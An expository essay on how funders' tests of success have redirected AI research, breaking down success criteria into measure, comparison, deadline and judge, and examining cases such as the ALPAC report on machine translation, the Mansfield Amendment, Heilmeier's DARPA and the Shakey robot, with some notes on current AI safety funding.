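# How funders' tests of success have redirected AI research, including safety research

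## Who pays for AI research and how each side judges it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the attempt to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. It costs more than researchers can pay themselves, so others have nearly always funded it. A sponsor is anyone who pays for research and can stop paying, such as a government agency, a company's management or a charitable grant-maker.

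Sponsors and researchers often want different things from the same work, and this has sometimes determined what people studied next. Older examples come from machine translation in the 1960s, US defence research, British AI and early speech recognition. Newer ones come from safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent serious harm from them. These include safety methods that also improved products, long-term safety teams inside AI companies, government safety institutes with new mandates, and sponsors with no product to sell.

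### The sponsors and what they want

The first money for AI research was private. In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation agreed to put $7,500 into a summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched AI as a field, although the foundation's own officers had doubts. IBM also helped but later became less supportive, and an internal IBM report of about 1960 argued against broad support for AI. By then the US Air Force and Navy were paying for much of the work. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), set up an office for computing. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, DARPA then supplied most of the American money for AI into the 1990s, and the federal government provided the vast majority of funding for university computing research as a whole. In Britain,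 public money came through research councils.

Officially, DARPA wanted AI research to be useful to the military. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, justified AI as a key to better command-and-control systems. But for the first ten or fifteen years, the researchers DARPA funded could treat the money as almost free of demands for immediate applications. Among these researchers, the scientists wanted to understand intelligence, while the engineers wanted a system that behaved intelligently and did not much mind how it worked.

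Companies now produce most notable AI models. In its *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI counted 95 released in 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from a university. The research group Epoch AI picks those models by hand, so this isn't a census, but the selection is very unlikely to account for such a large gap. Stanford HAI also found that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled that year.

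The companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier companies. They want models they can sell, but they may have other aims too. Anthropic, for example, evidently has two tests of success, because as a public benefit corporation it must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public mission, the responsible development of advanced AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that this duty could lead some investors to value its stock lower.

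Grant-makers pay for a fast-growing part of safety research. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, gave about $40 million in 2019. The largest grant-maker in the field, Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its stated aim in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* is to make progress on the most important and neglected problems.

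Other grant-makers have narrower interests, and a researcher would benefit from tailoring the same idea to each. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, describes Schmidt Sciences as focused on academic research, while the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, include speed limits and off-switches for AI. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, wants "practical technical solutions".

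### The four parts of a success criterion

A success criterion is the test someone uses to decide whether research has worked. "Useful research" is too vague to be one, because nobody could fail it. A criterion has four parts: what the person measures, what they compare it with, when they want the result by, and who judges it. If any of these is vague, people will tend to argue about that part.

Some sponsors write down most of their criteria for judging research. DARPA uses eight questions, the *Heilmeier Catechism*, to assess every proposed programme. They cover the limits of current practice, how long the work will take, and the mid-term and final "exams" that will check for success, but they do not specify who marks those exams.

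That omission matters more in AI than in most of computer science, because AI's measures of success are looser and more depends on who is judging. People can state AI's goals in ordinary language (a machine that thinks, a machine that learns), and the National Research Council observed that this makes performance hard to measure unless managers and researchers make a deliberate effort to agree on a metric.

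Researchers and funders can also judge the same work separately. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to a research network studying AI and children. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, the teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. The researchers therefore decide what the results mean, but OpenAI can use any criteria it likes to decide whether they deserve more funding.

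In *Criteria for scientific choice*, Alvin Weinberg (1964), who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that science would eventually need more support than society could give it, and that someone would then have to choose between fields. He separated internal criteria, which concern whether a field is ripe for progress and its researchers are good, from external criteria, which concern its value to technology, neighbouring sciences and society. Researchers tend to use internal criteria, while sponsors tend to use external ones.

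Bromley (2003), in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, gives the sponsor's view of the difference. As a physicist, Allan Bromley had enjoyed physicists' surveys of their field. When he became science adviser to the first President Bush, he found them much less helpful for setting a budget, because enthusiasts had written them and everything in them sounded worth more money. He proposed scoring research from 1 to 10 on six questions, including its potential for new understanding and its contribution to national security, and adding up the scores, weighting some questions more heavily if people agreed to beforehand. Two people could accept every score and still rank the projects differently if they disagreed about the weights.

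### An invented example

Suppose a company sells access to an AI model, and its safety team builds a method for finding faults in the model. The team tests the method by planting ten faults, and it finds eight. Using the method also makes the model 15 percent more expensive to run.

The method is a success as research because it found eight of the ten faults by the team's own deadline, compared with five for the best earlier method, and outside reviewers agree with the count. But it fails as a product feature. The product manager compares what the model costs to run, and what customers will pay for it, with and without the method. If the company spends $100 million a year on running the model, the method adds $15 million. If it caught eight real faults a year, each catch would have to save the company nearly $1.9 million to cover the added cost.

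Catching each fault might save the company money, but it may save very little when the fault mostly harms people outside the company. Economists use formal models of incentives to study this gap between the company's savings and the harm prevented. Both sides accept the same figures, and neither is confused or dishonest.

In that version the two sides differ on several parts of the criterion at once, but a difference on one part is enough. In each row of the table below, they differ only on the part named at the left. Both sides count faults found in every row except the first, and both take the earlier method's five as the number to beat in every row except the second.

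| Part in dispute | Researchers | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Faults found: 8 of 10. Success. | Running cost: up 15 percent. Failure. |
| Comparison | The earlier method, which finds 5. Success. | Human testers, who find 9. Failure. |
| Deadline | End of year three, when the method finds 8. Success. | End of year one, when it finds only 4. Failure. |
| Judge | Reviewers, who count a fault as found once the method flags the bad behaviour: 8. Success. | The product manager, who also wants the cause of the fault: 5. Failure. |

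The disagreement in the last row is the most troublesome, because both sides could have signed an agreement at the start that set the measure, comparison and date, and discovered only at the end that they meant different things by "found".

A mismatch is a case in which the sponsor and the researchers reach different verdicts on the same work because they use different criteria. Different motives alone don't create one. For example, in 1965 a Stanford group began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from chemical data. The program could satisfy both the group, which wanted to mechanise scientific reasoning, and NASA, which gave an early grant and was looking ahead to landing unmanned spacecraft on other planets.

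### Cancellation, pivot and relabelling

When sponsors and researchers judge the work differently, the research usually changes to suit the sponsor's criterion, because the sponsor controls the money. This redirection can happen in three ways.

Cancellation is the plain one. The company in the example stops paying and the team breaks up.

In a pivot, the funding continues but the goal or the method changes. The team might keep its goal but run its check on only one request in ten, which would cut the added cost from 15 percent to about 1.5 percent. Or the company might change the goal by telling the team to look only for faults that customers complain about. That could easily leave nobody looking for the faults that originally worried the team, even though the budget and headcount haven't changed.

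Relabelling means describing unchanged work in the sponsor's terms to keep it funded. The team might call its existing method a "reliability feature", for example. At first this redirects research only in a weak sense, because only the description changes. But once a sponsor believes it is paying for reliability, it can start to hire for reliability and set milestones for it, which may change the research too.

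A new name is weak evidence of relabelling, because people rename things for other reasons. Some users of expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists, began calling them "knowledge-based systems". The National Research Council explains that the word "expert" had implied more ability than the programs had. Those users were trying to lower expectations, which is unlikely to help anyone keep a grant.

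### What only looks like a mismatch

Plenty of research ends for reasons other than a disagreement with funders about what counts as success, but people who have lost their funding have some incentive to remember such a disagreement as the cause.

Sometimes the work fails by its own criterion. If the method in the invented example had found only two faults, the reviewers would have been as disappointed as the product manager. DARPA's Strategic Computing Program of the 1980s may be a real case, at least in part. Its contractors struggled to meet their high-profile milestones, and the National Research Council attributes this to trouble with the AI technologies themselves or with fitting them into larger systems. If the technology did not work, a more patient or more scientific sponsor might not have been any happier with it.

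A general budget cut can also be mistaken for a judgment of the research. DARPA's information sciences budget, which funded some of its basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996, but the figures alone don't show what anyone thought of the results.

Funding for safety research can swing in the same way, both up and down. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI completed their stock-market listings. By late November, Anthropic had listed, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, was worried that the frontier companies might lose perhaps 80 percent of their value. Chen suspected that several of the main safety donors have much of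 their wealth tied to AI. Grants could double or halve on such news without anyone having assessed the research.

Comparing cuts across a sponsor's programmes helps show whether a cut reflects a judgement of the programme. A sponsor that cuts every programme by a fifth probably hasn't judged any of them, but one that cuts a single programme by four-fifths and spares the rest probably has judged that programme, even if it blames a tight budget.

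A plan can also fail because circumstances change. In the 1980s several firms made expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers favoured. General-purpose workstations, notably those from Sun Microsystems, improved so quickly that the market for Lisp machines collapsed. This could happen even if buyers still thought the machines ran Lisp well.

### The question to put to every case

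An episode counts as redirection if the work would have continued had the sponsor applied the researchers' own criterion, because the sponsor's criterion then made the difference. Work on a method that finds two out of ten faults would have stopped under either criterion, so it does not count. A general budget cut does not count either, since the money goes whatever anyone thinks of the research. Nor do the Lisp machines, since even a buyer who cared only about AI programs could have bought a cheaper computer.

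The question is hard to answer because it concerns something that did not happen, and because researchers seldom write down their criterion in advance. After a cancellation, they may be tempted to recall a criterion that the work had met, so proposals, plans and reviews from before the decision are better evidence than memoirs. Researchers also disagree among themselves. An engineer may consider a project finished when a scientist thinks it has barely begun, and the answer then depends on whose criterion is used.

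A sponsor is not necessarily wrong to redirect work that its practitioners would have continued. Weinberg thought that high-energy physics had no end of interesting things to do, knew how to do them and had the best people. According to the reading notes *Criteria for scientific choice I, II*, he still rated the field poorly, because it shed little light on the rest of science and its bearing on human welfare and technology was "essentially nil". If practitioners were the only judges, such a field would go on forever, and so would almost any field with competent people and open problems. Whether a sponsor was right to step in depends on other evidence, such as what the abandoned work later turned out to be worth and what the sponsor got for the money instead.

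## Machine translation judged by early savings

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University gave the first public demonstration of machine translation, the use of a computer to translate text from one language into another. Their program had a tiny vocabulary and grammar, but it impressed people enough to bring in massive American funding (Hutchins, 2005, *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*). For the next decade the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for research, most of which aimed to translate Russian scientific writing into English.

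In 1964, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the three agencies' request. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in its progress.

*Language and Machines*, the National Academy of Sciences' 1966 report, gives two grounds in its preface on which an agency could justify supporting machine translation research. The first was that the field was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission. The second was a clear promise of cutting costs early, greatly improving performance or meeting an operational need. The committee thought that agencies had funded much of the work for practical reasons, so it applied the second test. It would compare machines with human translators on cost, speed and quality, and expect results soon.

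The same two grounds, and the same choice between them, appear in Pierce's (1965) draft *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*. The draft put past spending on machine translation research at $15 million and the average delay at the Air Force's translation service at about 180 days. These figures were later changed to $20 million and 109 days, but the verdict stayed the same, so it probably didn't depend much on either number.

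### Whether anyone needed more translation

The committee first asked whether the United States was short of translators, and concluded that it had too many. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to specialists at home, had about 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 of them in a typical month. In Washington, 523 people had registered for translation work. Scientists could also learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. The government spent only about $13 million a year on translation, and the committee was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry".

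Agencies were paying from $9 to $66 per 1,000 words for translation. Price was a poor guide to quality, which the government had no reliable way to measure, so the committee told the government to choose by the cost of getting a particular result. The Joint Publications Research Service was hard to beat by that standard because it charged a flat $16 per 1,000 English words.

Government research administrators met in January 1967 to discuss the report and denied that there was a surplus of translators. Titus (1967) reported their objections in *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation*. Some of the 523 were freelancers who could not take full-time jobs, some were in the country on visitors' visas, and others were bilingual people whose ability to translate technical material had not been tested. The Air Force had advertised two translator posts nationwide and failed to fill them.

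These are good objections to the Washington register, but they don't apply to the 4,000 contract translators. The committee had also asked government information offices whether a shortage of translators limited their work. Nine clearly said yes, but seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts, which a computer program would not have fixed. None of the intelligence organisations the committee met was asking for more money for human translation.

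### The price of raw output

The committee defined machine translation strictly, as going from source text to useful target text without human translation or editing. It concluded that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine in this sense. Computers could produce raw output, though, for $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, including typing the text in and out. The Joint Publications Research Service cost $21.60 for the same amount of Russian, which becomes about 1,350 words in English.

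The trouble was that raw output took longer to read, and readers' time costs money too. The committee put this into a formula for the saving on each 1,000 words:

saving = human cost − machine cost − (reader's hourly cost × number of readers × extra hours per reader)

It valued a reader's time at $10 an hour. It assumed that 1,000 words took 0.08 hours to read in a human translation and 0.16 hours in raw output. With N readers, the saving is therefore

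$21.60 − $7.63 − ($10 × N × 0.08) = $13.97 − $0.80N

Each extra reader reduces the saving by 80 cents, so the saving disappears at 18 readers, a figure people often round to 20. One agency made 175 copies of about 90 percent of its translations. If each copy had one reader, using raw machine output for those documents would lose $126 per 1,000 words. The committee imagined an agency that needed 11 million words of Russian translated a year. By its formula, using machines for everything would waste about $1.25 million, compared with about $14,000 for using human translators.

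The weak point is the assumption that raw output takes twice as long to read. It came from an experiment in which people timed themselves both reading and rating each sentence, which people don't normally do when they read a paper. The committee also cited a study by the American Institutes for Research in which readers of raw output were only 21 percent slower. With that figure, the break-even point would rise from about 17 readers to about 83, and the waste from using machines for everything would fall to about $150,000. Human translation would still cost less for a paper with 175 readers, but a paper distributed in 175 copies may not have that many.

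The formula also leaves out comprehension, which favored human translation, and speed, which favored machine translation. In the same study, physics readers' comprehension was 29 percent lower with raw output than with a human translation. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory regularly used unedited machine translations. An official there said it was no cheaper than human translation and that "no one is raving about the grammatical beauty", but it came much sooner. Those scientists also worked for the government, and they were satisfied with a product that failed the committee's test.

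### How good the translations were

John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, ran the experiment to find out whether anyone could reliably measure the quality of a translation. He took six English translations, three by people and three by computers, of passages from a Russian book, *Machine and Thought*. He drew 144 sentences at random and mixed the versions so that no rater saw the same sentence twice. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 English speakers who read scientific Russian scored the sentences on nine-point scales.

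Raters scored intelligibility directly, but Carroll had them score fidelity indirectly. After studying the translated sentence, the rater saw the original, or a careful English version of it, and scored how much it added. A high score meant that the translation had lost a lot of the meaning.

The undergraduates gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea, but only "after considerable study". The six translations ranked in almost the same order for fidelity. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, but every human translation was clearly better on average than every machine translation.

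This is the best evidence in the report, because the raters did not know which translation they were reading and the gap was large. The experiment doesn't show whether a score of 5.7 is good enough for a scientist who wants to know this week what a Soviet paper is about.

### Correcting the machine

The obvious remedy was postediting, in which a translator corrects the output. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio had been doing this since 1964, with a staff of 43 producing about 100,000 words a day. A document took 109 days on average, or 44 if it was urgent. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days for every 1,000 words, or about 75 days for a typical 8,000-word document. The delay came from queues, postediting and production, not from the computer.

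The Air Force's machine service cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, less than the $40 the Air Force paid for its own human translators but more than the $33 it paid contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service cost only $21.60, and the committee said it was "at a loss to understand" why the Air Force did not use that service.

The committee also called the cheaper service's translations superior, on thin evidence. Seven editors had ranked five documents from each service and placed the Air Force's behind. But the ten documents were translations of ten different texts, and one of the Air Force's five, which came last, was a rough draft by a human translator. Even with that draft included, the difference was not statistically significant. The administrators Titus interviewed added that the samples dated from 1964 and that the Air Force had improved its service since.

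In a separate test, 23 translators translated one passage by hand and postedited a machine translation of another. Eight found postediting harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one rated it between "easier" and "the same". The average speed was 8.7 words a minute for both tasks. The four fastest translators would have lost 34 percent of their output by switching to postediting, while the four slowest would have gained 37 percent.

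So the machine helped slow translators and hindered fast ones. In the body of the report, however, the committee quoted at length only a physicist who had found that postediting took as long as translating from scratch. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a retrospective on the report, reasonably objects that the committee emphasized the negative side of an inconclusive study. Still, a sponsor looking for early savings was unlikely to be impressed by a computer that saved no time on average.

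### The money for linguistics

The committee still wanted the government to support research on language and computers. It concluded that by far the most important result of machine translation had been its effect on linguistics. For example, most linguists had believed that ordinary sentences were grammatically unambiguous, until programs that analysed them found many possible readings. The committee recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, "as science", with linguists judging proposals on scientific merit and ignoring any foreseeable use in translation. In effect, this moved that part of the work from the second ground in the committee's preface to the first.

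Before publication, some reviewers feared that officials would read the report as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics as well as machine translation. They asked Pierce for a funding figure, which he gave in a covering letter. He wrote that small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive", so the work had to be done on a large scale. He suggested four or five centres at $600,000 to $700,000 a year each, or $2.5 to $3 million a year in total, mainly from the NSF. By the committee's count, the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation in ten years, or about $2 million a year. Pierce was asking for more per year than the agencies had spent on average on the research he wanted them to cut.

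The NSF followed the advice in part. Titus reported that by March 1967 the NSF's Office of Science Information Service had dropped all direct support for machine translation, and the Division of Social Sciences had taken over computational linguistics. The division renewed some grants, including one for two years at the University of Pennsylvania, and expected new applicants who had not known the money existed. Titus also doubted that the country had enough computational linguists to staff four or five large centres.

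The cut to machine translation is much better documented than the money that was supposed to replace it, and it is unclear whether the NSF ever paid anything like $2.5 million a year. In 1972 the NSF was still funding a study of the concept of a national centre or network for computer-based language research (Sedelow, 1972, *Language research and the computer*), which suggests that nobody had yet built one on a national scale.

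### Hutchins's objections

The first of Hutchins's three larger complaints about the report is that the committee considered only the American government's need to read Russian, and ignored commerce, industry and every other language. This is true, though the committee was answering the agencies that had asked. Demand of the kind Hutchins describes did appear. In 1976 the European Commission installed a system called Systran, and Canada began translating weather reports with a program called Meteo. A government thinking about its industry might have had reason to fund work on such uses, but an American intelligence agency had no particular reason to.

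Hutchins's second complaint is about the committee's comparison of later systems with the 1954 demonstration. The committee printed recent samples from four systems, in which guinea pigs became "maritime piglets" and many Russian words were left untranslated, and remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable. Hutchins points out that IBM and Georgetown had built the 1954 program solely to handle a restricted set of sentences. The later systems had to translate a text that their dictionaries had not been prepared for, and two of the four were still prototypes. The committee did say that the early results came from simple or selected text and were "deceptively encouraging". The comparison is a good warning about demonstrations but poor evidence that ten years of research had achieved nothing.

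The third complaint is that the $20 million total is too high. It includes $59,000 for ALPAC itself, about $35,000 for conferences, $101,250 for a British group, and nearly $1.4 million for work at the University of Pennsylvania that even then few people counted as machine translation. These items add up to less than $1.6 million, so Hutchins's lower figure of $12–13 million rests mainly on his estimate that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's grants went to computer equipment. He may be right, but the correction matters more to the field's reputation than to the committee's argument, which was about what future spending would save.

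Hutchins also concedes that the quality of the translations was "undoubtedly poor" and did not seem to justify the money. He thinks the committee was right to recommend machine aids for translators, such as automatic glossaries. In a German military test, translators had needed 66 percent more time on average when they had no glossary made for the text.

### How much the report changed

Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial American funding for about twenty years. But the decline had started earlier. The University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended their projects in 1962, and Harvard ended its in 1964. Georgetown, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no funding after 1963. Nelson wrote that the agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting funding for four or five years.

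Not all the work stopped in 1966. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The Air Force, which had supplied nearly half the money, had barely changed its programme by March 1967, although one Defense Department spokesman complained of "a climate of opinion" that made it harder to defend. In 1968 the field's professional society took "machine translation" out of its name and became the Association for Computational Linguistics. The research was changing too, so the new name may have been an accurate description rather than just a relabelling.

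One of the four samples the committee printed came from Computer Concepts, whose program Hutchins identifies as a forerunner of Systran. The Air Force installed Systran in 1970. Slocum (1984) explained that government agencies kept using such systems despite their bad name because they had no other way to gather information from Russian sources so quickly. Pierce went on to attack speech recognition too, and American sponsors later returned to language research with a different kind of test.

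### Whether the field had failed by its own aim

Hutchins, in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, thinks that machine translation had also failed by the researchers' own standard. If he is right, the agencies' insistence on early savings may have made little difference. The pioneers of the early 1950s had expected poor output and planned for people to edit it. By the mid-1960s most researchers assumed the goal was fully automatic translation at least as good as a human translator's, and no system came close.

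Some researchers had never accepted that goal. The groups at Georgetown and IBM were trying to build usable systems and expected them to have lasting limits. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher turned critic, had argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible in principle, and wanted systems in which people and machines shared the work. Satisfying the scientists at Oak Ridge was a small success by Georgetown's more modest standard.

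Even researchers who still aimed for fully automatic translation mostly agreed with the committee about quality. Victor Yngve, who led the project at MIT, told Pierce that machine translation served "no useful purpose without postediting". But he disputed the deadline. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be possible and economical, but he thought that it needed basic knowledge which nobody yet had, and that it was "anybody's guess" how long this would take. He took this as a reason to pursue that knowledge, though it gave a sponsor who wanted early savings a reason to stop.

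His colleague at Georgetown, Ross Macdonald, was bolder and predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years, given $150,000 a year. The committee's forecast proved more accurate. Commercial systems still needed human editors to produce anything fit to publish some thirty years after the 1954 demonstration had raised hopes, and for years after that.

ALPAC is therefore a case of redirection, but a narrower one than its reputation suggests. The NSF would probably have kept supporting machine translation if it had accepted Yngve's open-ended deadline. It would have had much less reason to do so if it had asked whether researchers were close to the fully automatic, high-quality translation most of them were aiming for. The report can't have caused the project closures that came before 1966, though the same impatience for practical results may have contributed to them.

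Today free software translates ordinary text between major languages in seconds, usually well enough to read without a human editor. It learned to do this from enormous collections of text, an approach that IBM researchers revived in the late 1980s. Little of it derives from the hand-written rules that most 1960s projects relied on, so ten more years of the same grants might not have brought it any closer.

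## US defence research judged by military use

While the sponsors of machine translation were losing patience, DARPA was still funding AI on very loose terms. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh explains that DARPA backed well-connected groups without competitive review or specific deliverables. He quotes Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, as writing that if AI was a servant of the military in those decades, it had "a wildly indulgent master". Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI and had few specific objectives for it.

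DARPA tightened its terms for AI funding after 1969, when Lawrence Roberts became head of its computing office. Much of the money for AI had come out of larger projects, but Roberts gave AI its own budget lines and divided them into subprogrammes. According to the National Research Council, this brought more scrutiny, because the office now had to justify AI to the Pentagon, the administration and Congress. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, the three main university centres, kept most of their money, but DARPA began to want interim reports and more tangible results from them.

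### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, with the Vietnam War dividing the country, Congress barred the Defense Department from spending money on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation" (*Public Law 91-121*, 1969, Section 203). People call this the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader who promoted it. Basic research remained legal if someone could connect it to a military function. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's work on machine intelligence, therefore overstates the restriction when it describes the amendment as a ban on basic research.

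The strict test legally covered only money authorised by that Act, for fiscal year 1970, although Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that the department was also applying it to money left over from earlier years. In October 1970 the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) replaced it with a much weaker test. A project now needed only a "potential relationship" to military work, and the Secretary of Defense decided whether it had one. In the same Act, Congress recommended that more of the government's support for basic research go through the NSF. Congress put the weaker test into the permanent US Code in 1988, according to the notes in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019).

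Mansfield had complained that the department spent $400 million a year on research unrelated to its mission. Officials replied, as Physics Today reported, that $400 million was their total for relatively basic research, and that much of it did bear on military needs. When they applied his test, they found very little to cut. In June 1970 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), described the results in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*. The Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434 of the roughly 6,600 projects under review. Of these, 220 had funding from that year, totalling $8.8 million, about 2 percent of the funds available for basic research. The long-run effect was larger, because many of the projects had run for years and would probably have continued.

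Nobody had told the reviewers what "direct and apparent" meant, so decisions depended heavily on who made them. In the Navy's general physics programme, the scientific officers closest to the work rejected five of 200 projects, but their superiors ended up rejecting 47. Air Force reviewers rejected 88 astronomy projects, and a senior official reinstated 73. The Navy stopped funding a 14-year study of tooth decay on the grounds that most sailors didn't stay in the service for long.

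DARPA disqualified none of its projects. Its director told Congress that he had begun steering the agency towards military work in late 1967, two years before the amendment. He said the main effect of section 203 on DARPA was that it now had to document each project's military relevance.

### Finding the proper phrases

Officials told the GAO that nearly any project could count as militarily relevant "by use of the proper phrases". The Navy had a category for projects whose title or stated objectives failed the relevance test but could be revised to pass it.

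One DARPA project was building general-purpose computer tools at two universities. It had cost about $4.1 million, and DARPA planned to spend another $5.5 million. The universities said its purpose was to provide tools for the behavioural sciences. In its statement of relevance, DARPA said the same tools could be used to look up the depths of harbours, explain why a few fighter pilots in Korea had shot down so many aircraft, and plan an airdrop of safe-conduct passes. The GAO thought the project might belong at the NSF.

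That project was not AI, but Roberts recalled doing something similar for AI. Roland and Shiman quote him as saying that the office wrote its submissions to Congress so that "the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations". He added that the amendment made the office take on more development work so that it could defend its overall mix of projects. The office therefore relabelled some work and changed some of what it funded, but Roberts gave no figures for how much of each it did.

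The evidence of relabelling is unusually good here because the GAO collected most of it within a few months of the reviews. It is harder to say what harm the relabelling did. It saved DARPA's projects in 1970, but it also left the agency with written promises about military uses, and a less indulgent director could ask whether it had kept them.

### Heilmeier's questions

That director was George Heilmeier, who came from the electronics company RCA. He was overseeing electronics and computer science for the Pentagon when the Defense Department set up a panel to assess DARPA's AI programme, following Britain's critical Lighthill report of 1973. The panel, known as the American Study Group, included some of the field's leading researchers but raised some of the same doubts as the British report. The National Research Council credits the two reviews with moving DARPA's money out of robotics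 and towards research tied to a mission. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran DARPA's computing office, disagreed about the British report, saying "it didn't affect this country".

Heilmeier ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. Roland and Shiman list six questions he asked about every proposal, two fewer than DARPA uses today. The questions covered the limits of existing methods, the state of the technology, the novelty of the proposal, how to measure success, which milestones and interim tests to set, and how Heilmeier could see progress.

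None of these six questions mentions the military, and a pure scientist could have answered them all. The last one makes Heilmeier the judge, while today's list doesn't specify who judges. The military part of his criterion came from his view of the agency. He mocked DARPA as "NSF West", a copy of the NSF on the other side of the Potomac, and wanted every programme to produce a practical application.

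By his own account, a group of AI researchers told him that his job was to give money to good people and not ask questions, which he called irresponsible. Others told him that AI researchers were too busy to write proposals, or that the subject was too complicated for outsiders, so he studied the material himself. He often concluded that the work was too unstructured to fund. The researchers might tell the story differently, but any sponsor might reasonably want to know how to tell whether the work was succeeding.

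Projects that could be put to use early did well under Heilmeier. Robert Kahn, who was connecting computer networks to one another, had no trouble justifying his work. Heilmeier also promoted computers built to run Lisp and a simulated naval command centre that could model war games for the Pacific Fleet. He cut speech research drastically after judging that it had missed its benchmarks, though many researchers disagreed. Basic research received about 60 percent of the computing office's money in the early 1970s and 42 percent by fiscal year 1980, with the rest going to applied research.

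### Shakey

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) opened an AI centre in 1966 under Charles Rosen. It aimed to develop machines that could gather and send information "in a hostile environment", so the work had a military purpose from the start. The centre soon committed to building a mobile robot called Shakey. Getting it to find its way around and move objects took a great deal of basic research, particularly on planning and machine vision.

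Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, worked on a list of facts about the world, such as which room a box was in. It described each action by the facts that had to be true beforehand, the facts the action would make true and those it would make false. For example, to push a box through a doorway, the robot had to be next to the box and the door had to be open. Afterwards, the box was in the new room and no longer in the old one. Given a goal, STRIPS searched for an action that would achieve it, then treated any unmet conditions of that action as new goals. It worked backwards until it had a sequence of actions the robot could start at once. Researchers on automated planning still describe actions in much the same way.

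The National Research Council counts STRIPS and SRI's vision research as lasting achievements, but says that the sponsor's changed expectations still exposed SRI to heavy criticism. Shakey moved slowly around a few specially prepared rooms, pushing blocks. A researcher could call that a success because the robot had produced general methods that worked, but it was of little use to a sponsor who wanted a military scout within a few years.

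DARPA's money for the robot ran out in the 1970s, and SRI's researchers moved to subjects with clearer uses. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, traces the career of Peter Hart, who had helped invent A*, a widely used method for finding the shortest route. Hart made his name again with PROSPECTOR, an expert system for geology, and in 1983 he co-founded a company that sold expert systems. The vision work gained a military customer when DARPA and the Defense Mapping Agency jointly paid for a system at SRI that automated parts of map-making, according to the Good Science Project's history of DARPA's computing applications.

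DARPA cancelled SRI's robot, Shakey, while the people and some of the methods moved to other work. The funder's test probably did redirect the research, since Shakey had yielded a new planner and better machine vision and would have had a strong claim to more money on scientific grounds. But SRI had offered DARPA machines for hostile environments, and Shakey was nowhere near being one. DARPA was judging SRI by the aim SRI had stated, but sooner than the researchers could reach it.

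### Whether there was a first AI winter

An "AI winter" is a period in which funding for AI and faith in it collapse together. Popular histories often place the first one between 1974 and 1980 and include Heilmeier's cuts in their account of it, but Haigh thinks this winter never happened.

Haigh's best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977. Haigh accepts that any slowdown at DARPA would have hurt a few elite laboratories. But those laboratories also produced most of the people who gave keynote speeches and wrote memoirs, so later accounts could easily have treated their bad years as a decline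 across the whole field.

This is a good argument against a collapse, but we can learn little from it about redirection, because someone who switched from robots to expert systems would have kept paying for a SIGART subscription.

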